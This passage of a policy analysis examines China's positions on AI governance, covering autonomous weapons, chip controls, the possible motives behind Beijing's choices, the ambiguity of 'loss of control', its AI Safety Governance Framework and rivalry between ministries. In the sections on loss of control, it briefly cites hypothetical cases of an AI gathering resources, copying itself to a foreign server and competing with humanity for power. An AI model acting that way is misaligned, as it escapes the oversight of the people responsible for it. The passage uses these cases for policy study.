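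Meng also raised the use of large AI models in wartime decisions, and said recent conflicts showed a more dangerous trend. China's five criteria don't cover these models, because the criteria concern weapons that carry a lethal payload. The 2022 paper also excludes autonomous reconnaissance drones from its main concern, on the ground that their autonomy plays no part in killing. That reasoning is less convincing when a drone's images go straight into software that recommends targets.

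Nothing known about the Chinese military's programmes contradicts China's proposed ban, but this is little reassurance because the ban covers such a narrow category that a very ambitious programme could fall outside it.

### Deliberate ambiguity?

Critics have accused China of strategic ambiguity since at least 2018. Lawfare sees an "apparent preference for optionality", or for keeping choices open, in China's changing papers. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called China's ambiguity "carefully cultivated" in November 2026. On this view, China gets credit for supporting a treaty while delaying any rule that would restrict its own forces.

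China says it is being careful with a technology that is still changing. Its 2022 paper argues that much of the technology has civilian uses, so a broad definition would cause more disputes and make any agreement harder to reach. It also says that autonomy at one stage of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that military AI should help protect civilians and reduce casualties among soldiers. China believes general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and even countries' right to use the technology peacefully. It makes a similar argument about development when it objects to American chip controls.

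China also has a practical reason to insist on consensus. A ban on autonomous weapons would not bind the main military powers if they rejected it, just as the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines does not bind China, Russia or the United States, which all stayed out of it. In 2021 Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, said that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. By that standard China should be among the first to accept limits, but it has not announced any specific limits on its own programmes.

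China has been fairly clear about which military uses of AI it would ban, and in principle it is more open to a binding treaty than Russia or the United States. It is vague about when negotiations should start and how much human control is enough. It could remove some of the doubt by saying whether an army may use a drone that attacks only tanks but can't be recalled.

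## What explains China's positions?

China's drive to catch up in technology explains most of its decisions about AI chips, and its wish to help write international rules explains much of what it signs and refuses abroad. Bargaining with Washington mostly affects when China acts. Its ambition to lead developing countries affects where it takes its proposals and how it words them more than what it will accept. Concern about AI risk has grown but has produced few binding rules so far. Competition between ministries could matter a great deal, but outsiders can document little of it.

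### What counts as evidence of a motive

Chinese officials make AI policy in private. As Abiri points out, scholars have to infer their intentions from public statements and successive versions of the rules, because China has no equivalent of US congressional hearings. Official texts show what leaders want people to hear, which may differ from their actual reasons for acting.

Interviews have other weaknesses. Most of the people who talked to Graylin and Triolo in Shanghai were unnamed, and they knew their remarks might reach Washington. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes surveys of influential members of China's AI policy community but likens them to focus groups. Participants ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven risks in early 2024 and much higher in early 2026. This is evidence of shifting opinion in one well-informed group, but not of what Xi Jinping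 or his ministers fear.

A lack of open opposition to a policy in China doesn't show that officials and companies agree with it. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of China's public discussion to "control, not consent".

The best evidence comes from government decisions in which two motives conflicted. The table shows what each motive would lead China to do.

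| Explanation | Chip controls | Limits on compute | Safety agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty and Party rule | Object when foreign rules reach Chinese companies | Refuse foreign inspectors | Sign texts that leave each government free to regulate |
| Catching up in technology | Seek the chips China can't make; protect the makers of those it can | Refuse any limit that would keep China behind | Accept promises that don't slow its laboratories |
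| Bargaining with Washington | Retaliate, then suspend the measures in return for concessions | Say nothing until Washington offers something | Make progress depend on chips or sanctions |
| Leadership of developing countries | Oppose the controls on behalf of everyone who lacks chips | Refuse limits that a few powers write for the rest | Prefer the UN; ask for training and access |
| Concern about AI risk | Treat chips as secondary; restrict dangerous Chinese exports | Explore limits, at least privately | Seek specific tests, thresholds and incident reports |
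| Competition between ministries | Issue conflicting or short-lived orders | Take no position, because no agency is in charge | Send different agencies with different priorities |

China's silence about compute limits fits at least two of these explanations, bargaining and competition between ministries, so its other decisions are more useful for choosing between them.

### Sovereignty and Party rule

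Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) argues that China's proposals for global AI governance prioritize sovereignty and state control, with little attention to anyone outside government. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds the same priority at home, where safety standards call for developers to filter training data and question their models until the answers are "safe". These steps give users some protection, but they also enforce the Communist Party's control of information.

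The rules on generative AI that China adopted in July 2023 support this view, because they eased the April draft's burden on developers but kept its political requirements. The Cyberspace Administration softened the draft's demand for accurate data and, according to Abiri, dropped a blanket requirement for advance licences. It kept the security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the duty to respect "core socialist values".

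Sovereignty is a less precise explanation of China's conduct abroad. It could mean that China refuses all outside constraints, or only those it did not help write. China's record contradicts the broader claim, since the country accepts international inspections of its chemical plants under a treaty it helped negotiate.

In *China's Approach to International AI Governance* (2025), Heng Wang describes a strategy of "selective shaping", in which China promotes its own institutions and standards in areas where it is strong. He contrasts this with China's entry into the World Trade Organization, when it adapted to rules that others had already written.

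China's conduct in internet governance has also changed over time. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes basic technical standards, give companies and engineers a large part in decisions. China has long accused both of favouring Western interests and giving governments only a consultative role, according to Tech Policy Press' *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model*. China would prefer to have the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union in charge.

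In practice, Chinese participants have worked within the existing system. In *Rising China and Internet Governance*, Nanni (2022) studied their role in both organisations, and in the body that sets mobile phone standards, using mailing lists, documents and interviews with 29 people. Chinese participants adapted to the rules more as their influence grew. Chinese companies and officials wanted the benefits of a global internet, so Beijing tightened its control through domestic regulation and technology instead of building a separate network. Nanni also found that the government does not fully control Chinese companies in these organisations.

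Development banks show a similar mixture. China helped found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, which Chatham House's *Engage China to Uphold Multilateralism* (2019) describes as fairly conventional institutions with more Chinese control. According to the paper, such "selective adaptation" would probably be more common than a hostile takeover of the international order, but the risk of a rival authoritarian model was greater in areas such as human rights and internet governance. AI governance overlaps with both of these areas.

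China wants a role in writing international rules, but it has also accepted rules written by others when it gained enough from joining. WTO membership gave it more secure access to foreign markets. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined 24 years after it opened for signature, recognised China as a nuclear power. This suggests that Beijing might consider an AI compute agreement that it helped to draft, especially if the agreement gave it access to better chips.

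China's decision not to sign the 2024 Seoul statement is better explained by a desire to help write international agreements than by a refusal to accept outside constraints. The statement was voluntary, so a government that only objected to constraints had little reason to reject it, and the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session. But the desire to help write agreements explains China's position at Bletchley less well, because China signed that declaration even though Britain had convened the summit.

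### Catching up

In congressional testimony, Chan described China's effort to build its own chip supply chain as a "Manhattan Project-like program". He says it accelerated after the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and the US chip controls of 2022 and 2023. Xi was already using competitive language about AI before most of these measures. According to Abiri, he told officials in October 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies.

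This motive best explains Beijing's treatment of the H200. The government let in some of the chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and kept most of them out of the rest of the market. The same motive also explains why MOFCOM plans to stop controlling AI technologies once they are no longer advanced.

Specialists disagree about whether China is trying to catch up in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Chan says that China's policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, calls AGI a top priority of the Party's technology planning and says that a government plan of August 2025 included targets linked to it.

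The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Jamestown also considers wide adoption essential to the Party's plans, and Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories use the term for a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat AGI as one of several long-term goals.

The answer affects how much a treaty would harm China. If Chan is right, a ban on the very largest training runs would do China relatively little harm, because a hospital or a car factory can do a lot with a smaller model, but if Jamestown is right, the same ban would block one of the Party's main projects. A limit as low as the one MIRI's researchers drafted would harm China in either case.

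The desire to catch up explains China's domestic rules less well. In 2023 the government dropped the licences but kept the political requirements, which it would also have dropped if it cared only about speed. Chinese developers still find the remaining rules burdensome. Officials do worry that too much regulation could leave China with "second-tier status" in the AI race, according to people familiar with their thinking who were quoted in a newspaper article reprinted by Mint.

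*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) combines the two motives by arguing that policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judge China's economy and technological position. The easing of 2023 fits this pattern, because Chinese companies were then well behind OpenAI. If the pattern holds, regulation should become stricter as Chinese models approach the best American ones.

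### Bargaining with Washington

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at Natixis, sees China's warmth towards Trump as an attempt to stop further export controls, and the Hong Kong outlet HK01 interprets China's own controls as a source of bargaining power. The best evidence for this explanation is that Beijing announced sweeping rare earth controls in October 2025 and suspended them a month later as part of a truce.

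Before the AI talks of September 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The broadcaster wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". It also said that Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, and subject them to outside audits, before asking China to restrict its models.

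The demand to separate security from competition restates China's main objection to the chip controls. If American negotiators accepted it for AI models, their Chinese counterparts could ask why it didn't apply to Nvidia's chips. Beijing gives up nothing by demanding audits, and the demand embarrasses Washington, although the Center for American Progress notes that the United States is already moving in that direction. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

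However, bargaining is a poor explanation for the outcome of the talks. In September China agreed to the incident channel, which Washington says it proposed, without any announced easing of the chip controls. A government trading its cooperation on safety for concessions would have asked for them first. China may have received something else in return, such as a successful state visit for Xi, but nobody has documented such a trade.

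China's refusal of the H200 also fits poorly with this explanation, because a government seeking better chips would be unlikely to leave good ones waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing could be holding out for Blackwell chips, but no Chinese official has said so.

### Leadership of developing countries

Xi presents WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees it as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. The offer might work because the likely customers, as she describes them, are governments that can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules made by others.

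Such an offer could reach many countries that existing initiatives do not include. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), citing a United Nations report, says that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

China has won support this way before. Hulvey (2022) examined votes on changes at the International Telecommunication Union and found that China gained backing, especially from governments that favour state control, by presenting its proposals as a defence of sovereignty. Most governments value sovereignty, so they could accept this argument more easily than one about Chinese interests. China's talk of equal rights to develop AI works in much the same way.

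China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* argues that supplying AI to South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia also strengthens China's position in debates about governance and spreads its state-centred view of human rights. It cites cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which people adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. These cases show that local buyers can have their own reasons to want censorship, but not that Beijing asked for it.

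China wants to lead developing countries, which explains why it prefers the UN and keeps asking for training and access. This aim does not explain its votes on autonomous weapons as well. Most developing countries supported the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on these weapons, but China abstained. Supporting it might have led to restrictions on China's armed forces.

### What do "controllable" and "loss of control" mean?

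Whether Chinese leaders fear AI itself is the hardest question to settle, partly because the key words are ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials have said for years that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*), but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina, says the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

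The slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" is weak evidence that China is concerned about AI escaping human control, because "controllable" has many uses. The newsletter AI Safety in China took the slogan in one 2025 essay as a sign of that concern. That reading is possible, but "controllable" could also describe a chip whose supply Washington can't cut off. In April 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, Xi spoke about both AI risks and China's need for its own chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

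The term "loss of control" (*shikong*) seems more specific. In July 2026 Xi called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was his first known use of the term about AI in particular, although he had used it in January about future technologies in general. His tone had also changed in a speech nine days earlier. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) summarises the shift as one from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

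Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. It proposed that AI is out of control if it fails to pursue the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

Under the same heading, the glossary quotes two different dangers from China's AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first, an AI system gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for power. In the second, terrorists learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An American researcher would call the first loss of control and the second misuse, but the framework's Chinese text uses *shikong* for the second and describes the first as AI escaping human control.

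Specialists therefore read Xi's speech differently. Arcesati thinks he may be more worried about AI behaving unpredictably, because he distinguished risks "inherent" in AI from secondary ones. But she doubts China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI that pursues the wrong goals. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement.

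Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives more weight to China's progress in AI. She says Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged. Now that those models are close to the best, she says, leaders have more to worry about and more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the change is sincere.

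The Shanghai interviews are just as divided. Graylin's contacts near the regulators equated safety with information control. He found that loss of control was largely absent from laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying more attention to it. Triolo met more of the safety community and was impressed. A leading AI safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". The two men may have reached different conclusions because they talked to different people.

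This ambiguity affects the China-US talks. According to a state media account, the topics for November included which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. Without an agreed definition, an American official might expect a report about an agent that copied itself to a foreign server, while a Chinese official might think the term also covers a chatbot that taught someone to make nerve gas.

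### Do China's own rules show concern about AI risk?

Domestic rules are better evidence of concern than speeches, because officials and companies have to work with them. The most relevant text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration published in September 2024. A second version followed in September 2025.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the second version of the framework, which covers nearly 30 risks. The framework advises developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. It says people should keep the final say at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in an official explanation that the framework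 had brought existential risks into Chinese policy. In China Daily, he described its new principle on loss of control as a guard against threats to human survival.

Sheehan and Singer do not think this is a performance for foreigners, though the official English translations of both versions could suggest it is. They note that the authorities released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and that the first had already led to new Chinese technical standards.

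But the framework is not binding, and the rules Beijing has chosen to enforce suggest different priorities. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Some of the first standards to follow from the framework concern labelling AI-generated content, but no comparable rule is known to require a one-click shutdown.

China also lacks a body with clear power to enforce an AI safety agreement. Graylin and colleagues include Triolo's account of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the country's most capable tester of advanced models. He found little public evidence that it could demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings would affect a regulator's approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

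Officials have gone beyond advice at least once. According to Mint, China has added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics. The addition requires officials to prepare for an AI disaster but not to prevent one.

Concern about risk explains the incident channel and Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons fairly well, but it explains China's approach to open-weight models poorly. The framework warns that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only remedy is to better assess the flaws these models pass on. MOFCOM's draft catalogue would give open releases an automatic licence.

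This record makes more sense if, as the Center for American Progress suggests, the Party wants above all to stay in power. An AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably believe they can manage Chinese laboratories, so they worry more about an American company releasing a dangerous model under pressure from investors.

If this is right, the fear is genuine but mainly about the United States. China would want warnings about American accidents and audits of American companies, but would see less need to restrict its own companies. That is close to what it has asked for. The theory is still a guess about what Chinese leaders think, and it may become outdated as Chinese models improve.

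### Do the ministries disagree?

Some of China's inconsistency may come from agencies with different jobs. The Cyberspace Administration worries about content and security, the Ministry of Commerce handles trade disputes, and the National Development and Reform Commission wants investment and growth. But no published account documents an argument between named ministries over AI chips, so this explanation depends mostly on comparing what each agency did.

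China's orders on chip purchases changed often. In January 2026 customs officers blocked imports of the H200 chip, and within weeks Beijing had reportedly approved some. Rival ministries could have caused this reversal, but so could a single leadership that kept changing its mind or was bargaining. Most press reports attribute the instructions to unnamed "officials", so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

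Chinese authorities differ more visibly over open-weight models. Bodies under the Cyberspace Administration warn about their misuse, while Xi encourages openness and MOFCOM promises quick approval. In July 2026, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop publishing their models. But the press reported that month that officials had discussed export restrictions with major companies.

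Graylin and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the laboratories had not heard about the planned restrictions, the government was divided, or the restrictions were narrower than the reports implied. The October draft supports the third, since it lets companies keep publishing. The government may still have been divided, as the automatic licence may be a compromise between officials who wanted control and others who wanted openness.

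Authority over exports seems to be shifting. The NDRC led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would need an export licence under the draft catalogue. MOFCOM administers China's export controls, so it might gain influence at the NDRC's expense. But MOFCOM also took part in the Manus case, and there is no sign that the NDRC objected.

Agencies also share the job of representing China abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a group of internationally connected Chinese experts who wanted a body that could discuss advanced AI with foreigners while remaining acceptable in domestic politics. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle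 for safety governance, while the Cyberspace Administration kept its influence through updates to the framework. A foreign government that wants to discuss loss of control over AI may therefore end up talking to trade officials, as the US government did in September.

Local governments have different incentives. According to Graylin and colleagues, Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor who attracts a fast-growing AI company does well on jobs, growth and innovation, and has little to gain by asking how carefully the company tests its models.

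Competition between agencies explains least about China's objections to American controls, its most consistent position. The Foreign Ministry and MOFCOM condemned the remote-access rule on the same day with nearly the same arguments, which Chinese officials have made since 2022. If the agencies disagree, it is over how much China should restrict its own companies, and MOFCOM's final catalogue will give some indication of which side has prevailed.
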